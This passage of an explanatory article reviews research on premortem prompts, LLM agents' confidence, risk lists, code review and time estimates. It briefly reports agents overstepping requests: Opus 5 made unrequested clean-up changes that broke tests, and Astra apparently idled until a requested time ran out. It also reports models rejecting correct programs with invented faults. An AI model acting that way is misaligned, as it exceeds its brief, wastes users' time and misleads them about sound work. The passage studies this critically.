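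No model in that experiment became too pessimistic on average. But acceptance rates fell much more than stated confidence did, so a user who looked only at the probabilities would have missed most of the change in behaviour. The researchers attribute the difference to risk aversion.

### Doubt that grew during the work

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's mean estimate three quarters of the way through the work was the only one below the success rate. It had fallen to 17%, as described earlier, but no bug-search prompt caused the fall.

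The researchers call this pattern "cold feet". Confidence fell on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. For GPT, the size of the fall had almost no correlation with the outcome (−0.03). For Claude, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (−0.20, p = 0.04), with confidence falling eight points more on successes than on failures. Claude's average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the successes must have started slightly ahead and ended slightly behind.

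The model that became too pessimistic could no longer tell good work from bad, but Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on, so its doubt may have contained some information. Its estimate of 67% was still 45 points too high.

The prompt for these estimates wasn't completely neutral. The researchers asked whether the approach was sound and whether the agent had identified the root cause, but they also told the rater to consider "signs of confusion", which may have lowered the estimates somewhat. The wording was the same each time, so it can't by itself explain why the estimates kept falling. Perhaps half-finished code looks worse than code that hasn't been started or code that appears complete. Claude's mean estimate was 17% near the end of the work but 61% for the finished patches, and the last quarter of the steps can hardly have changed the real odds that much.

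If a user had told the system to abandon any task rated below 30%, it would probably have stopped most of Claude's work, including many tasks that went on to succeed.

Coding agents don't always become less confident as they work, however. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real programming problems. All the Claude Sonnet models started out overconfident and became more confident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less confident. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of an agent's progress. An agent may rate its own unfinished work more favorably than an observer does, but neither study tested this.

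### What happens when the agent acts on its doubts

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the practical value of an agent's confidence depends on how it guides action. A planner who runs a premortem usually wants a better plan as well as a better estimate. Lowering the estimate doesn't fix the work, so it also matters whether looking for problems improves it.

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models. They collected 212 cases in which developers had changed a program and later discovered that the change had introduced a defect. They gave an agent only the original task, then checked whether its code did what the task required and whether it avoided the developers' defect.

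Eleven models completed 61% of the tasks on average, but only 15% without the defect. The main problem was failing to foresee the defect, since the five models that received a description of it fixed it 91% of the time. A premortem is supposed to provide that foresight.

The researchers also told three models to predict edge cases (unusual inputs or situations) that their code might not handle. The models had to do this before, during and after writing the code, and to test their predictions with their own scripts. To limit overreach, the researchers told them to stay within the requested behaviour and not to "harden unrelated parts" of the program. In a separate condition, the agent wrote its code as usual, then reviewed it and fixed any problems it found.

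| Model and instruction | Tasks completed (of 212) | Completed without the later defect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no addition | 179 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast edge cases | 175 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, review afterwards | 148 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5, no addition | 165 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5, forecast edge cases | 160 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5, review afterwards | 145 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no addition | 127 | 36 |
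| Claude Sonnet 5, forecast edge cases | 95 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, review afterwards | 121 | 39 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol forecast edge cases, it avoided the defect in 28 more tasks and completed only four fewer. Opus 5 also gained more than it lost. Sonnet 5 did worse on both counts, although its code passed 32% of the tests for the later defects instead of 29%. It failed 32 tasks that it would otherwise have completed. The two stronger models lost more completed tasks when they reviewed their work afterwards instead. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31 fewer tasks and avoided the defect in only 12 more.

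One of Opus 5's failures shows how this happens. The task was to fix a web library that released connections too early when a user cancelled a request. When told to forecast edge cases, Opus 5 anticipated a defect that the developers had needed a second change to fix. But it also made clean-up changes that nobody had asked for, and these caused the tests for the original task to fail.

Someone who pastes a premortem into a request for a plan could get a similar result, in which the model removes one real danger but also needlessly rewrites a sound part of the plan. The coding tests at least catch a change that breaks the original task, but they miss precautions that are harmless and useless. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalize unnecessary defensive code.

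## Lists of faults and risks that are not there

No published study seems to have asked a language model for the risks of the same plan with and without a premortem, then checked which of the extra risks were real. So nobody knows yet how many risks a premortem adds, or what share of them deserve attention. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends premortem prompts because helpful assistants can make a weak plan feel stronger than it is. That is a reason to ask for criticism, but it doesn't show how much of the criticism would be right.

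The coding agents that had to look for bugs before rating their work also reported faults, but the earlier results cover only their ratings. More direct evidence on the faults and risks that models list comes from engineers who scored risk lists that models wrote under other prompts, and from researchers who counted how often models reported faults in correct code.

### What a longer list gains and loses

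Precision is the share of the listed risks that are useful. Recall is the share of all the useful risks that the list contains:

Precision = useful risks on the list / all risks on the list

Recall = useful risks on the list / all useful risks, listed or not

Suppose a plain request about the invoicing app returns five risks, four of them useful, and a premortem returns twenty, six of them useful, including the original four. Suppose the plan has eight useful risks in all, though a real user wouldn't know that total.

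| List | Risks | Useful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Premortem | 20 | 6 | 30% | 75% |

The premortem added 15 risks, but only two of them (13%) are useful. The precision of the whole list makes the additions look better than they are because it includes the four useful risks that the user already had.

The longer list may still be worth reading. If each item takes ten minutes to check, the additions take two and a half hours. One of the two new risks might be the missing ten days for foreign tax rules, and finding it would be worth far more than the time spent checking. But someone who checks only five items from the long list, in random order, will find 1.5 useful risks on average, compared with four on the short list. The long list is better for that reader only if the useful risks are near the top.

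*Data-Driven Risk Modeling for Infrastructure Projects Using Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (2023) compares a general template with the risk registers (formal lists of risks) of real projects. It treats recall as the better measure because missing a risk is costly. However, adding items to a list can never lower recall, so a study that reported only recall would favour any prompt that made the list longer.

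*RiskRAG* (2025) measures this trade-off in software that suggests risks for an AI model by retrieving them from the documentation of similar models. With 15 results, the best of three retrieval methods reached a recall of 0.78, but precision was low and fell as the number of results grew. Precision was low partly because some results repeated each other in similar words and others concerned uses that didn't apply to the model. The reference lists were probably incomplete too, so some of the risks counted as wrong may have been real.

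### Risk lists that models have written

The most detailed count comes from *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), a study of a web tool that plans radiation treatment automatically. Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard method in which a team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each one. It resembles a premortem, but it goes through the process step by step and doesn't assume that the process has failed.

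Each team member chose one of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4, and prompted it in their own way. Together the models produced 190 possible failures. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant, implausible or too vague to act on, and removed 67 duplicates. The remaining 79 are 42% of the original list. If the team merged the duplicates first, as the method description suggests, it kept 64% of the distinct items. The team also removed failures that earlier expert analyses had found, but the published count has no separate category for these. Some of the discarded items may therefore have been real risks that weren't new.

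The experts then scored the 79 failures without looking at the models' scores. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying them gives a risk priority number.

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

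The models rated the failures as more serious and harder to notice than the experts did, but not as more likely. Only three of the 79 failures exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125 on the experts' scores, while the models' average score was close to it.

Part of the threefold gap comes from how the team merged duplicates. When two versions of a failure had different priority numbers, the team kept the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. With 67 duplicates, this could have raised the models' average considerably.

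The order of the scores is a bigger problem for a user. Nair and colleagues found that the models and the experts ranked a pair of failures the same way 53% of the time. Random ranking would give 50%, though they call the result modest agreement. A reader who checked only the models' top-ranked items would do little better than the reader in the example who picked five at random.

Although more than half of the list was waste, the three failures above the threshold were new. Experts had missed them in an earlier analysis of the same tool, which listed 290 possible failures. All three concerned responsibility, such as a user skipping a quality check, believing the software had done it. The study doesn't measure recall, and because the prompts varied from person to person, it can't show whether a failure-first prompt would have done better or worse.

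*Beyond Words* (2024) found a similar mixture in security risk analysis. Human experts were significantly more precise than the models. The models had higher recall, though not significantly. They also sometimes found risks missing from the reference answers, which the experts never did. The study used older models, including versions of GPT-3.5.

Duplicates are hard to count because a model can describe one risk in many ways. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared hazard analyses written by models. Matching items by shared words missed many paraphrases, and matching them by meaning found agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A study that treated only identically worded risks as duplicates could therefore count many reworded risks in a premortem as new.

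Tetteh and colleagues' software also shows that the length of a list can depend on the form the model has to fill in. For every action in a system, the software creates a slot for each of four ways the action could be unsafe, and in each slot the model must describe a hazard or explain why none applies. The analyses listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. A premortem usually has no slot for "none applies", so the model has no equally easy way to report that part of a plan is sound.

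A list of sensible items can also omit the ones that matter most. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tests whether models can name in advance the questions on which their own forecasts will differ. For a basketball game, one model named free-throw performance as possibly decisive, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The researchers pooled the predicted questions with those found by comparing finished forecasts and grouped the paraphrases. Fewer groups contained both kinds of question than when they shuffled the labels at random.

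This result is less bad than it sounds. Shuffling the labels shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so two lists that differ systematically will tend to overlap less than that. The result shows that the predictions were a poor guide to the later disagreements, but not that random guesses would have been better. The predictions for another set of questions came from eleven prompts, one of them a two-sided premortem, and there is no separate result for the premortem. A danger given the same weight in every forecast would not count as a crux, however serious it was.

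### Correct code judged faulty

A list of risks can't be checked against known answers, but a judgement about whether code is correct can. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave models a written requirement and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used over 700 Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and much smaller QuixBugs collections.

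They compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no answer. The second also asked for an explanation. The full prompt asked for both, plus a repaired program if the answer was no.

Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a false negative, because the right answer was "yes". Someone who sees a reviewer as a fault detector would call it a false positive or a false alarm. The table uses neither term and gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected, first under the direct prompt and then under the full one.

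| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% → 89% | 36% → 69% | 38% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% → 47% | 34% → 39% | 28% → 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% → 33% | 43% → 45% | 20% → 25% |

Jin and Chen say that the full prompt reduced accuracy by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. That range is right for GPT-4o, but Gemini lost at most 6 points and Claude at most 11.

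All the programs were correct, so this experiment can't show whether the stricter reviews also caught more bugs. The same two researchers filled that gap in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which pairs each correct program with a faulty one. They kept the same meaning of "false negative" and used "false positive" for accepting a faulty program. They also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two smaller open models. On HumanEval, the results were:

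| Model | Correct programs rejected: direct, with explanation, full | Faulty programs accepted: direct, full | AUROC: direct, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 59%, 73% | 2%, 0% | 0.86, 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 23%, 34% | 9%, 5% | 0.83, 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 34%, 36% | 2%, 1% | 0.86, 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 87%, 84% | 17%, 6% | 0.63, 0.55 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 31%, 49% | 7%, 5% | 0.79, 0.73 |

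(The AUROC figures are calculated from the error rates, as for the research proposals earlier.)

With the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty programs but rejected 77 more programs that were correct. A team could accept that trade-off if a single bug would be disastrous, but it's a bad one for most work. The strict instruction for judging research proposals produced the same pattern, although this prompt contained no instruction to be strict.

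The effect is well supported for GPT-4o but doubtful for Gemini. A later experiment in the same study ran the full prompt again as a baseline, and GPT-4o rejected 71% of the correct HumanEval programs, close to the 73% in the table. Gemini rejected 25%, slightly less than under the direct prompt, and its increases on MBPP and QuixBugs also disappeared. Claude's rate rose from 36% in the table to 46%. For Gemini and Claude, differences of around ten points between runs are as large as the whole effect of the prompt.

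### Does asking for a repair suggest a fault?

Jin and Chen propose that asking a model to explain and repair code makes it assume that something is wrong with the code. A premortem would encourage that assumption more strongly, since it presents the failure as a fact. Jin and Chen's prompt didn't strictly presuppose a fault, though, because the repair step applied only "if your answer was NO".

The prompt also asked for the verdict first, so a model like GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning before it answers, had to write "yes" or "no" before any explanation. Listing problems can't have led it to report a fault, as might happen in a premortem. The instructions for the later steps must have influenced the verdict before the model carried them out, possibly because a "no" gave it two more steps to do, while a "yes" ended the task.

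The explanations offer some support for this. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o contradicted itself, it rejected a program and then described it as if it were correct. It seems to have answered "no" first and then failed to find a fault, though 61 cases are few compared with the number of programs it wrongly rejected.

More often the models did supply a fault. Across all five models, the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections fell mainly into four groups:

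| Claimed fault in a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48% |
| The program breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" | 13% |
| The program fails a requirement that the model has misread | 12% |

The invented faults were mostly about whether the program worked and rarely about style or speed, so they are harder to dismiss at a glance.

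The experiments don't fully separate the effect of asking for a repair from the effects of asking for an explanation or using a longer prompt. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the neutral request for an explanation accounts for 32 of the 47 added points. For Llama, it accounts for the entire increase. Mistral provides the clearest evidence that asking for a repair has an effect of its own, because asking for an explanation lowered its wrong rejections on all three collections and adding the repair raised them well above the starting point.

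Length alone is an unlikely cause, since some longer prompts made models accept more correct programs. To isolate the effect of the repair request, a researcher could replace it with a step of equal length that applies to both verdicts, such as renaming the variables. Neither study includes that control. If presupposing a fault causes the errors, a user could avoid most of them by asking "What, if anything, is wrong with this plan?", but if asking for reasons causes them, softer wording won't help much.

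### Checking the faults on the list

In the earlier study, Jin and Chen tried two prompts without a repair step. In one, the model lists each item in the requirement, marks it as satisfied or not, and then gives a verdict. In the other, the model describes what the program should do and, separately, what it actually does, then compares the two. The table shows how much each prompt changed the share of correct programs accepted, in percentage points, compared with the direct prompt.

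| Model and prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, list requirements first | +20 | −15 | +8 |
| GPT-4o, compare behaviour | +33 | +5 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, list requirements first | +9 | +3 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare behaviour | +15 | −4 | +13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, list requirements first | +5 | +9 | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare behaviour | 0 | +6 | +3 |

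Most, but not all, of the changes are improvements, contrary to Jin and Chen's claim of marked gains for every model and collection. Their text also mistakenly gives GPT-4o's 20-point gain as 61 points. A more serious limitation is that this experiment contained no faulty programs, so the gains could come from better judgment or from leniency.

These two remedies need only a written requirement, and a user can adapt them to a plan. For the invoicing app, the model could first list what an on-time launch requires, such as an approved build and correct tax rules for both countries, then find the scheduled step that covers each one. A missing step is a fault that the user can verify by reading the plan. No one has tested this version.

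*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* describes a much more demanding remedy. When a model rejects a program and proposes a repair, the researchers run both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the repair changes nothing or breaks something, they overturn the rejection. If the original fails and the repair passes, they uphold it. If both fail, they return to the collection's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice.

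Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Acceptance of faulty programs rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

These gains are large, but they result partly from the method overruling the model with the same tests from the collection that determine whether a program works. A user who had such tests could run them on the program and skip the review. The improvement would probably be smaller for someone with only the extra tests, and the study doesn't report that case separately.

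Jin and Chen also suggest, without testing it, that a reviewer should have to cite the exact requirement a program violates and give an input that makes it fail. The premortem equivalent would be to quote the line of the plan that a risk threatens and describe the event that would cause the delay. "Week six assumes that the app store approves the first build" would meet that standard, but "Communication may break down" would not.

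A correct warning may also come with the wrong diagnosis. When models correctly rejected faulty programs under the full prompt, they described the symptom correctly in over 90% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and collection. Describing the symptom was often easy because "the output will be wrong" was enough. Likewise, a team could correctly predict in a premortem that a launch will be late, but misidentify the cause and fix the wrong thing.

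Past failures are another possible check. *PreFlect* warns that criticism of a plan can become speculative when the agent has nothing to base it on. The researchers gave an agent each task three times and, where it both succeeded and failed, had a model identify the planning errors that explained the failures. They grouped these errors into three types, such as not checking an answer against every condition in the task. The reviewer then looks for those errors in new plans. With this system, GPT-4.1 completed 58% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants, more than with any other method compared. That score counts finished tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the reviewer's objections were correct. A team with several past launches could build a similar list from its own records.

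### Risks that never happen

In code review, any fault that a model reports in a correct program is an error. Risk analysis is different because even a sound plan has real risks, and a model that lists some of them is not making an error.

The outcome also doesn't show whether a risk belonged on the list. Suppose the app store has a 10% chance of rejecting the first build, and a rejection would lose the team ten working days. The expected loss is one day, so a half-day check that prevented a rejection would be worth doing, even though nine builds out of ten would have passed without it. Someone who reviewed the list after a single launch would probably count the item as a false alarm.

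The usefulness of a listed risk also depends on who reads the list. Nair and colleagues showed their ten highest-scoring failures to two groups of clinical users in South Africa. Both groups agreed that staff might skip quality checks because they trusted the software, but said their clinics already assigned those checks to named staff. The same risk could be new to a clinic without that rule.

A fair test of a premortem would therefore need people to judge the items. *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) describes how to do this when no complete list of true risks exists. Several systems, built by different groups with different methods, each produce a list for the same organisation. A risk counts as correct if more analysts would include it than leave it out. For language models, a researcher could pool the risks from a plain request, a premortem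 and a human team, merge the duplicates, and hide each item's source from the analysts who judge it. The torpedo experiment used similar blind scoring to compare human teams. With a model, the researcher should also count the items that the analysts reject, since a premortem can easily add those.

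## Time estimates that are already too long

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. The usual remedy is an uplift, which raises the estimate by as much as similar projects overran. The planner takes a reference class of past projects, divides the time each one took by the time its team had estimated, and multiplies the new estimate by the typical result:

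Corrected estimate = first estimate × typical (actual time / estimated time)

If comparable app launches took one and a half times as long as planned, the formula raises an estimate of eight weeks to twelve. It would shorten the estimate to four weeks if those launches had taken half the planned time. But a planner who adds 50% without checking past cases is assuming that the first estimate is too short, and so is a user who tells a model to "allow for delays". That assumption is often false when a model estimates its own running time.

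### How long models expect to run

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks, from a "hello world" program to a long essay. Each model estimated how many seconds it would take to do a task, then did it. The table gives the estimate divided by the actual time, so a figure above 1 means the estimate was too long.

| Model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 |
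| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 |

The abstract's claim that estimates were four to seven times too long applies only to the two OpenAI models. Each small open model's typical estimate was too short. Their mean ratios of estimated to actual time are still above 1 because a mean of ratios gives more weight to overestimates. If one estimate is double the actual time and another is half of it, the ratios average 1.25, although the errors are proportionally equal.

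The right correction also varied within a single model. OLMo's estimates were 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones. GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual time was 8.87 at low reasoning effort and 3.78 at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer runs, which happened to come closer to the long estimates.

Six other tasks required several steps and tool use. GPT-5's estimates for these were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o overestimated two short runs by a factor of more than ten, but three of its four longest runs took more time than it had estimated. All four lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, so a time limit probably cut them off. A model that usually overestimates can still give an estimate that is far too low for a run where it gets stuck.

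Newer agents on longer tasks also tend to overestimate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then had the agents do the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and included coding, office work and research. The study produced 660 usable forecasts.

| Agent | Forecasts too long | Median forecast | Median run | Typical error | Average bias |
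|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | about 3× too long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4× too long |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3× too long |

The typical error includes misses in both directions, whereas overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average bias. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of its bias. Fable's typical error would barely fall if its forecasts were divided by 1.3, because some are too high and others too low. Adding 50% to every forecast would increase the average bias of all three agents, to about 4.5 for Sol, 2.1 for Astra and 2 for Fable.

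Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that this is the reverse of the human error, which they cite from a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross. They also tested whether the bias depended on the length of the task by fitting this line:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(run time)

If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to run times. β was 0.89 for Fable and Sol, so their fitted forecasts grew about eightfold when the run time grew tenfold. For Astra, β was 1.12, and the fitted forecast grew about thirteenfold for the same increase. Sol's overestimate was therefore not confined to short tasks.

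In an earlier pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program. Opus's forecasts looked good because it happened to take 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long.

In another pilot on the same kind of task, Sol's time estimates already tended to be too long. They grew longer when it could read the program's documentation, and longer still when it could explore the program with tools. A premortem also brings up more details, so it might have the same effect, but the pilot did not include one.

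### When adding 50% helps

Suppose an agent estimates that adding a second country's tax rules to the invoicing app will take 50 minutes, but it takes 10. A 50% uplift makes the estimate worse by raising it to 75 minutes. If the two developers estimate eight weeks for the whole app and ship it after eleven, the same uplift gives twelve weeks, which is much closer than their first estimate.

| | First estimate | With 50% uplift | Actual time | Error before and after | Uplift helps if the work takes more than |
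|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | 50 min | 75 min | 10 min | 40 → 65 min | 62.5 min |
| App launch | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 11 weeks | 3 → 1 weeks | 10 weeks |

The last column is the midpoint between the two estimates. A 50% uplift reduces the error only if the work takes more than 1.25 times the first estimate. If the work overruns by 10%, the uplift increases the error, even though the first estimate was too short.

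Extra time is justified when the record of comparable launches supports it. The developers may want a date they can promise to a customer, which should be later than the date they think most likely. If their estimate is eight weeks and nine in ten comparable launches took no more than 1.8 times their estimates, a promise of 14.4 weeks has about a 90% chance of holding. If nine in ten launches estimated at eight weeks had finished within ten, the same promise would be padded.

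A padded estimate can also make an agent take longer if the user turns it into an instruction. In a separate experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. When they asked for 16 times as long, Astra ran about 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable less than twice. Yet for each agent, nearly two thirds of the tasks got the same score with the longest request as with the shortest, and only about a quarter got a better one. In some runs, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up. If a ten-minute task is estimated at 75 minutes and the user tells an agent like Astra to work for that long, it may use the full 75 minutes.

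### The agent's time, a person's time and the delivery date

The agent in the example needs ten minutes to write the tax rules, while a developer might need two days. Customers might still wait three weeks for the feature, because a tax adviser has to check the rules and the app store has to approve the new build. Evidence that a model overestimates its own running time doesn't show that it overestimates the developer's time or the customers' wait.

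Models give different estimates depending on whose time the question is about. In a pilot with 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol about three times. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the estimates by only about 10%.

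So a user who asks "How long will this take?" without saying who will do the work may get an answer that is off by a factor of three or four for their purpose, a much larger error than a 50% uplift could fix. For short tasks, the models' estimates for themselves were no shorter than their estimates for a person, but for long tasks they were about a tenth as long. In an extreme case, Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding a programming tool called LuaJIT would take it eight hours and would take a person 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

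The pilot did not compare the human estimates with how long people took, so they could be too long or too short. Other researchers have made that comparison, with mixed results:

- Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate how long an expert would need for security puzzles from hacking competitions. Both models consistently overestimated. But the actual times were first-solve times, and the first person or team to solve a puzzle is likely to be faster than a typical expert.
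- On a set of real software problems, Liu and colleagues found that the same two models squeezed their estimates into too narrow a range, so the estimates did a poor job of separating the longer tasks.
- Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) relies on Claude's estimates of how long people would need for tasks without AI. In a comparison with the time developers had actually spent on software tasks, Claude overestimated the short tasks and underestimated the long ones.
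- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. The two were within a factor of two to three on average, and their logarithms had a correlation of 0.83. Agreement with people's estimates is weaker evidence than agreement with measured times, since both could be too short.

If a model overestimates how long people take on short tasks and underestimates how long they take on long ones, applying the same increase to every estimate makes the short-task estimates worse and may improve the long-task ones. A project plan contains both kinds of task, so developers might need to cut the model's estimate for changing a button and raise its estimate for the whole payment system.

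None of this measures how long a project takes to deliver. A model could overestimate every coding task in the plan and still give a launch date that is too early, because it left out the three weeks of waiting for the tax adviser and the app store. That wait is far longer than any plausible error in the agent's ten minutes, so it would be a mistake to cut a project schedule because agents overestimate their running time.

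Agents can also underestimate their own resource use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working through whole tasks, then showed each model its own run up to a certain point and asked how much more it would use before finishing. The models estimated tokens, the units of text they read and write, in three of the four kinds of task, and money, time and storage space in the fourth, a warehouse simulation. In all four, every model underestimated the remaining amount more often than it overestimated it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) likewise found that coding agents systematically underestimated their token use before starting. A user might therefore need to lower an agent's estimate of minutes and raise its estimate of cost, and a general instruction to be less optimistic can't do both. As with the earlier warnings, its effect depends on the starting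 bias. However, these studies used different models and tasks from *AgentTime*, so they don't show one agent making both errors.

### Giving the model past cases

With a log of past durations, there is no need to guess whether a model's estimate is too long or too short. Garikaparthi recommends that developers of agent systems record how long each type of task takes and look up the answer instead of asking the model. If the agent's last five tax-rule tasks took 8 to 14 minutes, the user can use that range instead of the agent's estimate of 50 minutes.

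The log has to come from runs under the same conditions as the new one. GPT-5's ratios at different effort settings suggest that a record of quick runs would be a poor guide to slow ones, and the provider's servers also affect how long a run takes.

Telling the model about its error may help too, but the evidence is weak. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 estimate and complete five tasks, told it how far off one of the estimates had been, and gave it five new tasks. The average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times the actual time. But the new tasks were different, so they may have been easier to estimate, and individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

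The feedback also resembles an uplift in reverse, because a model told it was "4.2 times too high" could divide every later estimate by 4.2. That would make its estimates too low for any task it had not overestimated.

Tests of outside-view prompts on project durations are hard to find. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the model, before it considers the details, to list several reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and weight them by how informative they are about the case. A planner could adapt it by asking for durations instead of probabilities. But the researchers tested it only on forecasts of events, so their results don't show whether it would make a schedule more accurate or just longer.

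The closest work on effort uses story points, which software teams assign to tasks to show their relative effort. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used data from 16 software projects and found that models estimated story points more accurately when the prompt contained example comparisons between tasks, such as which of two needs more effort. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) comes even closer to using a reference class. Its software retrieves similar past tasks and gives them to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, which bases its estimate on them. Developers can see the retrieved tasks and object if they are not comparable.

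Better story points wouldn't necessarily lead to better dates. Story points aren't units of time, so a team has to use its past speed to convert them into weeks. They are also usually people's estimates, not measurements of the work. If the developers habitually underestimate payment tasks, a model that learns from their past points may do the same, and a researcher who scores it against those points would count this as success. For the invoicing app, a record of how long past tasks took would be a better reference class than their story points.

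Including past cases in a prompt also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Liu and colleagues included calibration anchors, which are reference points across the expected range of difficulty, and the models still overestimated how long the security puzzles would take. They didn't test a version without anchors, so the anchors may still have reduced the error.

### Ranges too wide to schedule by

A user can ask for a range instead of a single number. The natural way to test ranges is by their coverage, the share that contain the actual value. About nine in ten of a model's 90% ranges should contain it. But a model can also get high coverage by giving very vague ranges, since a range of one day to ten years would contain almost every launch.

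Lin and colleagues therefore scored both coverage and width. A range that misses the actual value scores 0. One that contains it scores:

Score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) / actual value

The score can't fall below 0, so a range at least as wide as the actual value scores 0. If the app ships after 11 weeks, a range of 9 to 13 weeks scores 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. A range of 6 to 20 weeks also contains the answer but scores 0 because it is 14 weeks wide. A range of 8 to 9 weeks scores 0 because it doesn't contain 11.

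The five models' ranges contained the actual value between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Training could raise this rate, but mostly by making the ranges wider. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict how many more tokens an agent would need for a box-pushing puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens. They varied the width of the ranges in the training examples.

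| Width in the training examples | Coverage | Error of the range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remaining amount | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 90% | 170% |

The widest ranges span two fifths of the token limit, and their midpoints are far from the actual values, even though their coverage is excellent. A debiasing prompt that asks a model to "give a wider range to account for uncertainty" could similarly raise coverage without giving the model any more information about the project.

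A wide range can still be useful. Suppose the two developers could start another contract in week 14. Given a range of 9 to 13 weeks, they can probably accept it. Given a range of 6 to 20 weeks, they can't tell whether to accept, because they should if the early end is right and shouldn't if the late end is. If the contract started in week 26 instead, 6 to 20 weeks would be precise enough, although its score would still be 0. A range is too vague to schedule by when its two ends call for different decisions and the answer doesn't indicate which end is more likely.

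The same applies to an agent's run. Fable's typical error was a factor of 2.6, so a realistic range around a 15-minute forecast would have to span at least 6 to 39 minutes, and many runs would still fall outside it. A range this wide is precise enough for overnight work, but not for someone who needs the result in half an hour.

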